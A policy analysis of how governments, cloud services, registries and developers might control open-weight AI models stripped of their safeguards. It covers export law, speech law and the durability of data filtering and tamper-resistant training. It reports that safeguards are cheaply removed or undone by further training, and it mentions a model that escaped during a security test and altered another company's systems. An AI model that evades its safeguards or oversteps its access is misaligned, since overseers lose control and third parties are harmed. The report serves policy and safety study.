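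Rozenshtein also suggests that an answer that helps somebody build a cyberweapon might itself be a controlled export, because the regulations define "technology" to include information needed to develop or use controlled items. But that would justify blocking only particular answers. To justify cutting off all foreigners, the government would have to show that Anthropic's filters could not reliably block those answers, which the two sides disputed.

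A software company with employees in Canada sued on June 23 to overturn the directive. A week later the government withdrew it and told Anthropic that it no longer needed a licence for either model (Cybersecurity News, *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, 2026). Because of the withdrawal, a court may never decide the question.

Even a clear ruling for the government would have done little to control open-weight models. The directive worked because Anthropic could switch its models off. Lawfare noted that on June 13, the day after the letter, Z.ai published GLM-5.2 under a licence that lets anyone use it. The directive did not affect that release. If Commerce sent a similar letter to the developer of a published American model, the developer could cite the exemption for published software, and it could not switch off copies that people had already downloaded.

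A government can also delay a release without issuing an order. On June 26, another American developer said that, at the government's request, it was giving its new models first to a small group of trusted partners. Mayer Brown links this to a June 2 presidential order that set up voluntary cooperation on releases. But according to MacCarthy's August article in Tech Policy Press, the administration's voluntary safety reviews apparently leave out open-weight models, where delaying release matters most.

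### Where export controls can still work

Khawam (2026), in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, accepts that developers lose control of weights once they publish them. Khawam argues that export controls can still work, but only at the right chokepoints, where a government can act on a few parties instead of everyone who might hold a copy.

The January 2025 rule relied on controlling both unpublished weights and the chips needed to produce them. A foreign government that knows how a model is designed still can't reproduce its weights without running thousands of advanced chips for months, so the bureau tightened controls on large chip exports at the same time.

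Chip controls and controls on closed weights don't help much against safety-removed versions of models that are already public. Removing safeguards doesn't take a large cluster of chips. Both controls can help earlier, before a model's weights are public. Chip controls can delay the next powerful base model if its developer depends on American technology, and tight controls on closed weights can keep a closed model from being stolen and released.

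Export law is also poorly suited to this problem because it distinguishes foreigners from Americans. Just Security points out that controls on open models would do little about misuse inside the US. They would also force developers to check the identity of everyone who downloads a model, which would largely end open access. Legitimate users abroad, such as a hospital in Kenya, might have to apply for the weights.

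### Keeping Chinese models out

About 38% of the safety-removed repositories in the 10a Labs survey derive from Chinese base models. American export controls on weights don't apply to most of these, so some politicians have proposed restricting imports. In early 2025, Senator Josh Hawley introduced a bill to ban importing AI models from China and exporting American models to China, including open models. Congress has not passed it.

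An import ban on weights is much harder to enforce than one on goods. An officer can stop a car at a port, but a model arrives as an ordinary internet download, possibly from an American server that already holds a copy. Authorities could order hosting sites to remove Chinese models, though takedowns have limits. They could also punish people for downloading the models, but they would have to find out what people have on their own computers.

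By July 2026, the Trump administration was considering narrower measures. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said it could sanction Chinese AI companies if it found that they had stolen intellectual property by distilling American models. Other options under discussion in Washington that month were adding Chinese developers to the Entity List, restricting government purchases, and issuing warnings.

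Entity List designations, purchasing rules and official warnings would affect different groups. The Entity List names foreign organisations to which Americans can't send controlled items without a licence. Listing a Chinese developer could deprive it of chips and software, but would not by itself stop anyone from downloading its models. Purchasing rules apply only to government agencies and their contractors. Warnings have no legal force, although a company's lawyers may take them seriously.

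Sanctions could go further by forbidding Americans to do business with a developer, but the main sanctions statute exempts "informational materials". According to the Harvard Law Review, a hosted model and its answers arguably qualify for this exemption. The argument would probably be at least as strong for a file that anyone can download, so sanctions would be more useful against paid services than against free weights.

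On November 20, Reuters reported that Trump administration officials had discussed requiring US companies to state on their websites that they use Chinese models. The report, published by AsiaOne as *Trump administration weighs forcing US firms to disclose Chinese AI use* (2026), described the plan as a way to discourage such use without new restrictions, which might anger industry or Beijing. It was unclear whether the idea had much support. At that point, officials had not restricted or punished Chinese AI companies.

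The Republican chairs of two House committees went further in a report the same day, recommending barring Chinese open-weight models from federal contract work and sensitive infrastructure and building up American alternatives, according to The Record's *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke from House chairmen* (2026). They also warned that removing the models later would take years. Their recommendations have no legal force unless Congress or the administration acts on them.

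### Why a ban on use binds companies more than individuals

A company that uses a forbidden model leaves evidence. Its engineers know which model they installed, its customers may ask which one it uses, and its cloud provider bills it for the computing. It also has money to lose and contracts that require it to obey the law. When the House chairmen began their inquiry, they could write to Airbnb, DoorDash and the maker of the coding tool Cursor. Airbnb said in response to the Reuters story that it used only a few Chinese models and ran them through approved American providers.

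Someone running a model with its safeguards removed at home leaves much less evidence, because they have no customers or auditors. Police might find the file if they seized the computer while investigating another crime. A ban could then add a charge, but it would not have prevented that crime. It might still deter a law-abiding hobbyist who knew about it.

A ban on Chinese models would therefore mostly affect people who pose little risk of criminal misuse. Thomson Reuters, which owns Reuters, uses a substantially retrained version of Alibaba's Qwen, and a US government website used an Alibaba model to help people search proposed regulations. Such a ban may have other justifications, including hidden faults in the models and dependence on a rival country. But the country where a base model was made is a poor basis for controlling models without safeguards, because most of those that 10a Labs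 found derive from Western base models.

### China's proposed controls

The Chinese government could restrict the spread of Chinese models much earlier than the US government can, because it has authority over the developers before they publish. So far it has mostly encouraged them. Webster notes that in July Xi Jinping called for openness and open source, but also for stronger risk awareness and for AI to remain secure and controllable (*Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?*, 2026). Webster thinks the government insists on both openness and security, and at the time of writing had not decided how to balance them.

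In October China's commerce ministry proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies, including some involving models, agents and computing clusters. According to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026), the draft covers the deployment of restricted models overseas but not foreigners' use of a model through a website, app or programming interface. In this respect it is similar to the American rule of January 2025 and the reverse of the June 2026 directive.

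The draft would exempt technology already public through open-source releases or research papers, so it would not affect Chinese models now in circulation. New open-source exports would go through a simplified licensing process. A developer with an unpublished model on the list would apparently need permission before releasing its weights worldwide, so the government could refuse or delay the release. It is hard to predict how often it would do so. The ministry said that most AI technology would remain freely exportable and that preventing misuse was one of its aims.

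The ministry has not yet adopted a final list. Until one takes effect, exporters of the listed technologies must register in advance, according to ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026). A strict final list could reduce the supply of new base models to people who modify them everywhere, including in the US, more than any measure now under discussion in Washington.

### What EU law asks of developers and modifiers

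The EU's AI Act (2024) doesn't prohibit publishing weights. Since August 2025 it has placed duties on developers that supply general-purpose models in the EU, wherever they are based and whether or not they charge. They must document each model, give information to companies that build on it, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. Developers that release a model under a free and open-source licence, and publish its weights and design, are exempt from the first two duties. A licence that restricts who may use the model doesn't qualify.

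The exemption does not apply to models with "systemic risk", which the Act presumes for any model that took more than 10^25 operations to train, a tenth of the American threshold. The developer of such a model must test it for dangerous abilities, reduce the risks it finds, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft, even if it publishes the weights. Protecting the model against theft matters before release, but makes little sense once anyone can download the weights.

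Since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to fine developers for breaking these rules. It can also require them to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. Recalling an open-weight model would affect little beyond the developer's own download page.

Under guidelines the European Commission published in July 2025, someone who modifies a general-purpose model takes on a developer's duties if the change uses more than a third of the computing used to train the original. For a model trained with 10^25 operations, the threshold is about 3.3 × 10^24. Removing safeguards takes far less, so a person who publishes a version without them has no duties as its developer unless the Commission changes the test.

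The American rule of January 2025 had the same gap for a similar reason. Both governments chose to measure the amount of computing because it is easy to count and usually tracks a model's ability. But it is a poor way to tell whether safeguards have been removed, because a modifier can remove them without changing the model's ability much. A test based on the modification's purpose would work better, though regulators would then have to judge intent.

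### Laws against particular tools

Some laws target tools made for a single crime. The UK government's Crime and Policing Bill, introduced in February 2025, would make it a crime to make, adapt, possess or supply an AI tool for creating images of child sexual abuse, with a maximum sentence of five years. Its definition of such a tool includes information in electronic form, so it can cover a file of weights. British law already made it a crime to create or possess the images.

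Unlike an export control, this offence applies to anyone in the country who has the file, for as long as they have it, regardless of how they got it or whether it is public elsewhere. It doesn't cover copies abroad, but it does cover those on private computers, and police don't have to prove that the owner used the file. Few legitimate users would object, since such a tool has no lawful purpose outside authorised testing.

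The offence's narrowness is also its main limit. It covers tools made or adapted to produce abuse images, which includes a small add-on trained for that purpose but not a general image model that is merely capable of it. Such a law is even harder to apply to a language model with its safeguards removed, because the model's maker has adapted it to answer any request rather than for a particular crime.

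Tools that digitally undress people in photographs raise the same difficulty. The UK government announced in December 2025 that it would ban them. A ban on apps sold for this purpose is simple to define, but most of the leading image-editing models that AI Forensics tested would also undress people, and their developers had not necessarily built them to do so. To cover those models, the law would have to require developers to prevent this use, and someone could then remove the safeguards from a downloaded copy.

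The US has concentrated on the images that models produce. The Take It Down Act, which became law in May 2025, makes it a crime to publish intimate images of people without their consent, including AI-made ones, and requires platforms to remove them within 48 hours of a valid request. It applies regardless of which model produced the image, but only after someone has published it.

American officials have also taken legal action against services. In August 2024 the San Francisco city attorney sued the operators of 16 undressing websites under laws on unfair business practices. A court order can affect a website's operator, its domain name and the payment system that most sites have. Closing a site that used a downloaded model would leave the model in circulation, but customers who could not run it themselves would lose access to it.

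### Are published weights protected speech?

A US law against publishing weights would face a challenge under the First Amendment, which protects freedom of speech. When the government asked for comments on open-weight models in 2024, several organisations raised this objection. The Abundance Institute argued in its *Public Interest Comment* (2024) that the amendment limits the government's ability to restrict the publication and use of open models.

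The argument goes back to the 1990s, when the US government treated strong encryption software as a kind of weapon and required a licence to export it. Daniel Bernstein, a doctoral student at Berkeley, wanted to publish an encryption program and a paper explaining it, but the State Department refused permission for both. He sued and won. An appeals court agreed that source code was speech because cryptographers use it to express ideas precisely, much as mathematicians use equations.

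But the appeals court withdrew that opinion so that more of its judges could rehear the case, and the government settled before they did. The ruling therefore has no legal force, although other courts have followed its reasoning. In *Junger v. Daley* (2000), another appeals court held that the First Amendment protects encryption source code. In *Universal City Studios v. Corley* (2001), a third said the same about a program for unlocking DVDs but upheld an order against distributing it, because the order targeted what the program did and affected speech only incidentally.

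Rozenshtein (2024) argues in *There Is No General First Amendment Right to Distribute Machine-Learning Model Weights* that these cases don't extend to weights. People use source code to explain ideas to one another. Weights are billions of numbers that even experts can't interpret directly, and their main use is to make a computer do something. They are closer to object code, which the appeals court in Bernstein's case expressly left out of its ruling.

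Weights don't count as speech merely because people can learn something from them. Rozenshtein borrows an example from the legal scholar Orin Kerr, who said the best way to explain a new padlock may be to hand someone the padlock. If that made the padlock speech, almost every object would be speech, and the legal distinction between speech and conduct would disappear.

Two other replies to Rozenshtein are better. The first is that weights resemble scientific data, which the First Amendment may protect even though people don't read it for pleasure. Rozenshtein answers that people mostly use weights to run a model and seldom as a description of anything. The second is that users may have a right to the model even if the weights aren't speech, just as the government couldn't ban a video game on the ground that players never read its code. Rozenshtein accepts that such a right may exist but notes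 that most people use hosted models and don't need the weights.

That answer is less convincing when people want a downloadable model because hosted ones refuse their requests. A law aimed only at models with their safeguards removed might also be harder to defend than a general licensing rule. In the DVD case, the court could say that the order had nothing to do with the program's message, but a ban that depends on which questions a model will answer looks more like regulation of content. The government would probably have to tie the ban to specific dangerous abilities, such as helping to build weapons, instead of to a general willingness to answer.

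Mark and Scher (2025), in *Governing AI R&D*, reach a similar conclusion to Rozenshtein's. They think the First Amendment probably protects the algorithms behind a model but not its weights. Even if it did protect the weights, they think courts would probably allow the government to require approval before release. They see a larger obstacle in administrative law. Congress would have to give an agency the power to run an approval system, and the agency might then write rules too slowly to keep up with the technology.

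No court has settled whether model weights are speech under the First Amendment. Vagle (2026), in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, argues that lawmakers should build speech protections into any licensing system regardless of the answer. This seems sensible, because such a system could survive a ruling that weights are speech, while one that assumes they are not might be struck down in its first lawsuit.

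### Duties before release

Many people who oppose a ban on open-weight models still want the models' developers to have legal duties. MacCarthy (2026), in *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models*, calls a general ban "a terrible idea" but sees no reason to exempt these models from safety reviews. One of his examples is Meta's Muse Spark 1.1, a closed model that got onto the internet during a security test and altered another company's systems. Meta planned to publish the weights of the next version, and MacCarthy argues that this version should still be tested.

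A review can be useful even if anyone can remove a model's safeguards afterwards. Evaluators can remove them first and measure what the model can then do, as OpenAI did with gpt-oss, and base the decision on that result. MacCarthy gives a weaker reply to the usual objection that such reviews are pointless. He argues that people can defeat the safeguards of closed models too, through distillation or further training. But the provider of a hosted model can withdraw a customer's altered version, and a distilled copy is usually worse than the original.

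Just Security proposes a similar approach, in which developers would assess each model before release, taking into account what comparable models already allow, and independent bodies would check their work. Models that could help design biological weapons, for instance, might go only to vetted researchers, while most others would remain open to everyone. The approach would apply while the developer still has the only copy, regardless of the user's nationality.

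Because reviews need consequences, MacCarthy would outlaw any model that fails one. He thinks such a ban could be enforced. He notes that governments ban guns and child abuse images even though criminals still obtain them, and he thinks a ban would push dangerous models underground, where ordinary companies and users would not go. He adds that people usually get weights from a site such as Hugging Face or run them on rented servers, and that American law can reach both.

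This is persuasive for the largest models, which few people can run at home, but less so for models that fit on a good graphics card and can be shared by torrent. A ban is also much easier to enforce if developers have to pass the review before publication, because the government then only has to stop one company from releasing one file. If it finds the danger later, it has to pursue every copy.

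The harder problem is developers outside the US. MacCarthy wants the US to cooperate with China on narrow technical risks, and to require companies to comply with American safety rules if they sell to American customers. That requirement would give the US some leverage over Chinese companies that sell hosted access to their models. A developer that only gives its weights away has no American sales to lose, and would have to comply only if its own government required it.

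## What can still be controlled once copies are out?

After a model's weights have spread, companies and governments can still control some of the machines and services that people use to run it. This works best for the largest models, because few people own a computer that can run one. It has almost no effect on models that fit on a laptop, which include a large share of the models now online with their safeguards removed. It also becomes less effective over time, because an ability that requires a rented server today may be available in a model that runs on a single gaming graphics card in about 18 months, and possibly much sooner.

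### How much memory a model needs

A computer needs enough memory to hold a model's weights, also called parameters. The amount is easy to work out, because a byte is eight bits:

memory in bytes = parameters × bits per parameter ÷ 8

A model with 8 billion parameters stored at 4 bits each needs about 4 GB of memory, so it fits on an ordinary laptop. A model with one trillion parameters needs about 500 GB at the same precision, or at least seven data-centre chips with 80 GB of memory each. Running either model takes some additional memory, which grows with the length of the conversation.

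Real files are somewhat larger than the rule predicts, partly because developers store some weights at higher precision. Kimi K3, which the Chinese company Moonshot AI released in July 2026, has 2.8 trillion parameters and should take 1,400 GB at 4 bits each. Hyperstack, a chip rental company, measured the file at 1,561 GB.

Anyone with a laptop can therefore run a small model without going through a company that might refuse, but many users of the largest models have to rent hardware. According to *Kimi K3*, an article from the rental marketplace Vast.ai, one server with eight of Nvidia's newest chips can run the model of that name, but such a server costs too much for many teams to buy. Vast.ai profits when people rent, and there are cheaper ways to own enough memory. Kimi K3 uses only 104 billion of its parameters for each piece of text it produces, so most of the parameters can be kept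 in slower memory. A forum post, *Hosting 3T-Class MoEs (Kimi K3) on Recycled Hardware*, proposes using an older server with ordinary memory and a graphics card instead of a chip cluster costing over $100,000. That setup would be slower, which some users might accept.

### What the companies running the models can see

Cloud companies usually let customers run what they like on rented machines. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) lists what these companies already record for business reasons, including chip type, hours used, power drawn and network traffic. These records can reveal a large job, but not whether a model refuses harmful requests, because a model with its safeguards removed needs the same memory and computing power as the original. The model's developer may see even less. For example, under Mistral AI's terms for models that customers run through a cloud provider,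 Mistral cannot access the customer's data.

Other companies host open-weight models and charge customers to use them. These companies can normally read each request, so they can screen it with a classifier even if someone has removed the model's own safeguards. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026), which reviews 20 ways to govern models in use, also concludes that platform controls can still work after such changes to the model.

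Together AI, an American service of this kind, updated its terms in May 2026. The terms allow it to monitor customers' use and to suspend a customer to prevent a credible risk of harm, and they forbid material that encourages criminal conduct. But customers can choose "Zero Data Retention", which means the company keeps their requests and answers only while processing them. A classifier could still block a harmful request when it arrives, but staff could not later find that one account had sent fifty versions of it.

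Outsiders can partly check what such a service is running. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (Li, 2026) cites a study of 31 services offering Meta's Llama models, in which 11 gave answers that didn't match Meta's original weights. Quantisation could explain some of the mismatches. An inspector could test whether a service filters harmful requests by sending it some.

### Services that sell the absence of refusals

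Some companies openly sell access to models with their safeguards removed, so customers don't need hardware that can run them. Venice, the best-known example in the 10a Labs survey, offers 144 models, including ordinary ones from the leading developers. 10a Labs reports that Venice charges $0.20 per million tokens (short pieces of text) of input for one of its uncensored models.

According to the *Privacy* page of Venice's documentation, the company doesn't store what users ask or what the models answer. In its most private mode, the user's device encrypts the request and only a sealed area of the computer running the model can decrypt it, so Venice passes on text it can't read. Venice may still process the customer's account or cryptocurrency wallet, the chosen model, the amount of text and the IP address. It could therefore block a customer or remove a model, but in this mode it couldn't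 judge an individual request.

Encryption doesn't have to prevent filtering, because a classifier could run inside the sealed area and block a request without any person reading it. But a company that advertises models without refusals has little reason to install a classifier unless the law requires it.

Venice also resells access to outside companies' models without telling those companies who is asking. The companies can read and block a harmful request, but they can't close the user's account or tell whether fifty attempts came from one person or fifty. Only Venice can do those things, and it has chosen not to keep the text of users' requests.

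A model's developer has some influence over larger services through its licence. Under the Kimi K3 licence, a company that sells access to the model, or to a modified version, needs a separate agreement with Moonshot if its revenue exceeds $20 million in any 12 months. Moonshot could make filtering a condition of those agreements. Smaller services need no agreement, and the public licence's only safety condition is that users obey the law. Services can also set their own conditions, as NVIDIA does for its hosted trial of Kimi K3.

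### Customers who go elsewhere

A customer whom Together AI bans can get the same open-weight model from another service, whereas no rival has its own copy of Claude to sell to a customer whom Anthropic bans. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* notes that a refused customer can also split work between cloud companies or countries, and each company's records cover only its own machines. A service that is strict on its own may lose business without preventing much harm. A rule for every service in a country would avoid that, but customers could still go abroad.

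Countries also disagree about what AI models should refuse to do. One reseller's *Terms of Service and Content Review*, written to comply with Chinese law, bans using its AI services to generate pornography, violence or political content, and commits the reseller to helping the police with suspected leaks of state secrets. An American service would allow much of the political content. Countries could agree more easily on crimes that nearly all of them punish, such as fraud.

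But governments also want their own companies to win customers. *Open-Weight Diplomacy* (Sharma, 2026) describes China's strategy as giving the weights away and selling the services around them. A government competing for customers may hesitate to burden its cloud companies with checks that foreign competitors avoid, and the United States has the same reason to hesitate.

### Application stores, registries and payment companies

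Some people may use open-weight models only through apps, so app stores can also limit misuse. In April 2024, Apple removed several image apps from its store after the news site 404 Media found advertisements promoting them for making nude pictures of people without consent and sent Apple links to the apps. In January 2026, the Tech Transparency Project, a watchdog group, found dozens of undressing apps in Apple's and Google's stores, and both companies then removed some. Both stores already review apps before accepting them, so these cases suggest that their reviewers miss a lot or don't look hard enough.

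Code-sharing sites hold programs that most app stores would reject. The 10a Labs survey found nine malware generators on GitHub that use models with their safeguards removed. GitHub could delete the generators without deciding what to do about the models. Deletion would inconvenience people who can't write their own, though copies would probably remain.

Model registries could have a wider effect, because many of the applications that 10a Labs found direct users to the same registry. But that registry still offered a family of safety-removed models by default during the survey. *Open at the Edge, Captured at the Center* (2026) argues that running models at home has created a new kind of centralisation, in which a few organisations control where people get models and how they load them. It describes Hugging Face, which also converts files and connects directly to the software that runs them,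 as approaching an "obligatory passage point". These organisations could make an ordinary model the default or stop listing safety-removed ones, but they couldn't stop people from loading files they already had. Anyone can also modify open-source software to remove a block.

Payment companies can pressure a business to change its practices without having any control over the models themselves, as they did before Civitai banned models of real people. This only works on businesses that need card payments. Most models with their safeguards removed are free to download. A service that accepts cryptocurrency can survive losing its card processor, though it will probably lose customers who don't want the trouble of paying that way.

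Pressure at any of these points can also drive activity out of sight. *Operationalizing NCII and CSAM Law in the Age of AI* (2026), which covers sexual images made without consent and child abuse material, notes that researchers have mapped the hosting and payment services behind undressing sites, but warns that many such signals are easy to falsify and disappear when models move to file-sharing sites or private chats. Applications have already begun to move this way. The 10a Labs survey found 110 that mention the messaging service Telegram, where an automated account can give people without technical skills access to a model with its safeguards removed.

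### Checking who rents computing

Several researchers want companies that rent out computing to know who their customers are, as banks must. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) describes a strict version in which customers would prove their identity and declare a purpose. Cloud companies would log what customers use, report suspicious activity and refuse large amounts of computing to anyone unverified. Regulators would audit the records.

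In January 2024, the US Commerce Department proposed requiring American cloud companies to verify the identity of foreign customers and to report any who trained large AI models that could help with cyberattacks. The rule never took effect. If it had, someone abroad who rented servers from these companies to run a model with its safeguards removed would have had to identify themselves. The companies would not have had to report that customer, because the reporting requirement covered only training.

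Running a model takes far less computing than training one. Renting an eight-chip server for five hours uses 40 chip-hours, whereas OpenAI used 2.1 million to train gpt-oss-120b, over 50,000 times as many. A threshold low enough to catch the person renting that server would also catch a huge number of ordinary businesses. Checking people who pay for a model's answers instead of renting machines is harder still. Ansari points out that training customers are few and identifiable, while requests to a running model are small, numerous and often sent by other programs.

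Cloud companies could look for suspicious activity instead of checking everyone. *Comprehensive AI governance requires addressing non-model gains* (2026) suggests automated monitoring that stores a customer's logs only after a precise filter detects signs of misuse. It also considers looking for unusual amounts of computing, such as when someone uses a model to search code for vulnerabilities, but concludes that such use probably wouldn't stand out. It adds that critics consider identity checks for cloud customers incompatible with privacy rules.

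Verified accounts can be stolen, too. In December 2024, Microsoft sued a group that had used customers' stolen credentials to access its hosted AI service, then sold that access along with instructions for making harmful images. The court let Microsoft seize a website the group relied on. An identity check would have led investigators to the customers whose credentials were stolen, but Microsoft could still cut off access once it noticed the misuse.

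Ansari finds that 15 of the 20 measures rely on technology already in commercial use. That is encouraging, but the ratings are mostly one person's judgement and cover only major commercial providers. Ansari rates none of the 20 as adequate against a government that runs its own models, and treats models on private computers as outside their reach.

### How quickly models shrink

Control over rented machines lasts only while people need to rent them. A Hugging Face community article, *Two Years of Local AI on a Laptop* (2026), tracked the best open-weight model that would run on the most expensive MacBook Pro. The best model's score on one index of general ability rose from 10 in May 2024 to 47 in May 2026. The laptop's maximum memory stayed at 128 GB, and the speed at which it could read that memory rose by only about half. Nearly all the gain came from better models and better compression.

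The author calls this a doubling of intelligence every 10.7 months, but a score of 20 doesn't mean twice the intelligence of a score of 10. The scores also come from full-precision versions, which usually do slightly better than compressed ones. The file sizes are more informative. In October 2025, the best model for the laptop took 63 GB and scored 33. By April 2026, a 15 GB model scored 46, and many more people own a computer that can hold 15 GB.

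In August 2025, Epoch AI, a research group, estimated that a model running on one gaming card costing under $2,500 could match the best models from 6 to 12 months earlier. It warned that the real delay might be longer because developers tend to tune small models for particular tests. In 2026, Epoch AI found that the best open-weight models of any size trailed the best closed ones by about four months. Subtracting the second delay from the first leaves only two to eight months when an ability can be downloaded but needs more than a gaming card to run. This range is rough because the two estimates come from different years and use different measures.

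Other estimates are longer. Osman (2026) predicted in *The Desktop Frontier* that a model running on a gaming card with 32 GB of memory would match GLM-5.2 in roughly 18 months. Li cites a finding that ability per parameter doubles about every 3.5 months. If that continued, a model with 8 billion parameters would match today's trillion-parameter models in about two years, because making up the 125-fold difference in size would take about seven doublings.

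Li also gives a reason to doubt that small models will catch up in everything. Better training can compress reasoning into fewer parameters, but isolated facts still have to be stored, and a model holds only about 2 to 4 bits of factual knowledge per parameter. At 2 bits, an 8-billion-parameter model has room for about 2 GB of facts, compared with 700 GB for Kimi K3. Across 100 open-weight models, Li found no significant improvement over time in how many obscure facts a model of a given size stored. Tasks that depend on rare knowledge may therefore require rented servers for longer, though users can partly get around this by giving a small model documents or a search tool.

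Cheaper hardware matters less for now, but if laptops with more memory go on sale at ordinary prices, its effect will add to that of the other trend.

### Are access providers best placed to act?

In *Open Models, Closed Minds*, an article for the law and economics site Truth on the Market, Stout (2026) argues that companies providing access to models may be the "least-cost avoiders", meaning they can prevent misuse more cheaply than anyone else. They can see new accounts, payments, attempts to hide a location and patterns in users' questions long before a regulator could. Stout adds that courts are more likely to uphold restrictions on services than on freely published files. *You Can’t Export-Control the Future*, from the same site, makes a similar case and compares preventing misuse to preventing fraud.

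The legal part of this argument is strong, but the practical part fits hosted models better than open-weight ones, because Stout's main example is a company protecting its own model from distillation. Even a company in that position may not be able to prevent abuse. Stout cites Anthropic's disclosure that three Chinese developers had collected more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. That is an average of fewer than 700 exchanges per account, which may look like ordinary use until someone connects the accounts. Services running open-weight models would have to connect accounts across competing companies. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) recommends shared early warnings about misuse, but says these methods can't fully replace seeing how people use downloaded copies.

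Cloud and payment companies can still hinder anyone trying to sell a large model with its safeguards removed to thousands of customers, because the seller needs many fast machines and a way to get paid. The main objection is that determined users will run models themselves. This is already true for small models, and no rule for cloud companies will change it. For the largest models, a user can buy an old server, but it will run slowly and serve only one person.

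Rules for these companies would do the most good in the months after a powerful model comes out, before smaller models catch up, so they would have to be in force by then. Nearly three years have passed since the US proposed identity checks for cloud customers, longer than people will need rented machines by any of these estimates.

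## Can safeguards be built to survive in the copies?

Safeguards can partly survive in the copies. If a developer leaves dangerous knowledge out of a model's training text, the model never learns it, so removing the model's refusals does not unlock it. This is the most durable safeguard researchers have found, but someone who has the missing material can train the model on it for less than $100 in computing. Safeguards added after training have held up much worse. Neither approach is suited to preventing hacking, which relies on ordinary programming skill. Before releasing gpt-oss, OpenAI therefore assumed that attackers would defeat the safeguards and measured how dangerous the model could then become.

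Controlling downloads would matter less if every copy lacked dangerous abilities and resisted attempts to restore them. Casper and colleagues, who list 16 unsolved technical problems in the field, say developers can only try to make removing safeguards burdensome, because anyone who holds a model's file can undo any safeguard in it with enough data and further training.

### Leaving knowledge out

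A language model picks up most of its knowledge in pretraining, the first and longest stage of training, when it learns to predict an enormous amount of text. Later training teaches it to refuse requests but leaves the knowledge in place. Filtering material out of the pretraining text keeps the model from learning it.

For *Deep Ignorance* (2025), O'Brien, Casper and colleagues trained several models with 6.9 billion weights from scratch, some on ordinary text and some on filtered text. They filtered out biology related to biological weapons, and measured what the models knew with questions that are harmless in themselves. In the main training text, the filter deleted every document flagged by a list of key terms, about 8% of the total. In the last stage of training, it kept flagged documents that looked harmless to a classifier. Filtering added less than 1% to the computing needed for training.

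The filtered models showed no loss of unrelated abilities. On the harder of two tests of hazardous biology, they did no better than chance. The researchers then tried to teach them the missing subject with up to 10,000 training steps (small adjustments to the weights) on about 300 million tokens of relevant scientific text. The filtered models resisted this more than ten times as long as models with the best safeguards added after training. Further training on Wikipedia articles, which resembles what an innocent user might do, restored none of the knowledge in the filtered models but quickly disabled the safeguards in the other models.

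Removing refusals adds no knowledge to a model. If developers had filtered the training text of the base models behind the thousands of safety-removed models on Hugging Face, most of those copies would comply with every request but would still lack the filtered knowledge.

Filtering might not work as well on the best current models. O'Brien and colleagues' models were weak for their size, and Kimi K3 has about 400 times as many weights. A larger model might learn a subject from the few documents a filter misses, or work some of it out from harmless ones. Multiple-choice tests are also a rough measure of knowledge. On the original biology test, always picking the longest answer scored 46%, so the researchers removed questions that other models could answer from the choices alone.

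A filtered model can also use knowledge from an outside source. When the researchers put a summary of the relevant paper in the prompt, the filtered models answered questions about the paper well. A search tool could also supply such knowledge. O'Brien and colleagues point out that a person could use the search tool directly, so the model might add little. Casper and colleagues suspect that a model that lacks knowledge of a subject would be worse at searching for information on it, as human novices are, but they know of no direct test on large models.

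One safeguard added after training stopped models from using text supplied to them, and it worked well alongside filtering. But none of the models withstood further training combined with supplied text.

### The cost of putting it back

*The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues, 2026) estimates that a training run of ten thousand steps costs only about $50 in rented chips. The paper also tests filtering on protein models, which learn from protein sequences much as language models learn from text. Leaving viral proteins out of the training data made the models, especially the larger ones, worse at predicting those proteins, and barely affected predictions about other proteins. Yet training on the missing sequences restored the lost performance for less than $80, even in the largest model, which had 3 billion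 weights. That model needed at least three times as much computing as one with 650 million weights, so the cost may become an obstacle at much larger sizes.

Filtering material out of a model's training data helps only to the extent that the material is hard to find elsewhere. For now, it is probably harder to get than the computing power for retraining. O'Brien and colleagues report that the biology dataset they used for retraining belongs to a set of research datasets and tests that cost over $200,000 to make. That dataset is fairly harmless, and assembling truly dangerous material would take rarer expertise. Protein sequences, by contrast, are mostly public, so Maiwald and colleagues suggest controlling access to the most sensitive biological data as well as to models.

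However much effort it takes to restore the model, only one person has to do it before others can download the result. Still, far fewer hobbyists are likely to collect material on biological weapons than to run a free tool that removes refusals.

Researchers have since made filtering more effective. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, removed individual words and phrases from the training data instead of whole documents. They used medicine as a stand-in for a dangerous subject because their models, with at most 1.8 billion weights, were too small to have dangerous abilities. The largest filtered model predicted medical text about as badly as an unfiltered model trained with one seven-thousandth of the computing. Removing whole documents had a much smaller effect, equivalent to training with about one-thirtieth of the computing. Both methods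 worked better on larger models.

Glarou and Jaggi (2026), in *DETER*, also used medicine but combined filtering with a second safeguard. After every 50 ordinary training steps, they took one step that made the model worse at predicting medical text. Their largest model, with about 1 billion weights, needed 2.09 million tokens of medical articles to reach the level of an unfiltered one, compared with 0.10 million after filtering alone. The ratio between these two amounts grew from about 3 in their smallest model to 20 in the largest. But 2.09 million tokens is only about 0.01% of the text used in pretraining, so undoing the safeguard still took very little training.

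Filtering alone failed after 100,000 tokens in Glarou and Jaggi's study but withstood some 300 million in *Deep Ignorance*. The studies used models of different sizes and measured different things. *Deep Ignorance* tested whether a model could answer questions, while Glarou and Jaggi measured how well it predicted medical articles, a score that may improve as soon as the model picks up their vocabulary and style. Comparisons between methods within each study are therefore more reliable than the absolute token counts.

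### Safeguards added after training

Once a model is trained, its developer cannot filter the text it learned from without training a new one. Researchers have therefore looked for ways to make a finished model lose an ability, which they call unlearning, or keep its refusals when somebody modifies it. An early attempt, *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (2024), presented its method as the first to withstand rigorous attack.

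Later tests were much less favourable. O'Brien and colleagues left the method out of their own comparison partly because two earlier studies had found that it resisted further training poorly and damaged the model's fluency and other abilities. According to Casper and colleagues, developers often report that such defences withstand thousands or tens of thousands of training examples, but the best last only several hundred training steps when other researchers attack them.

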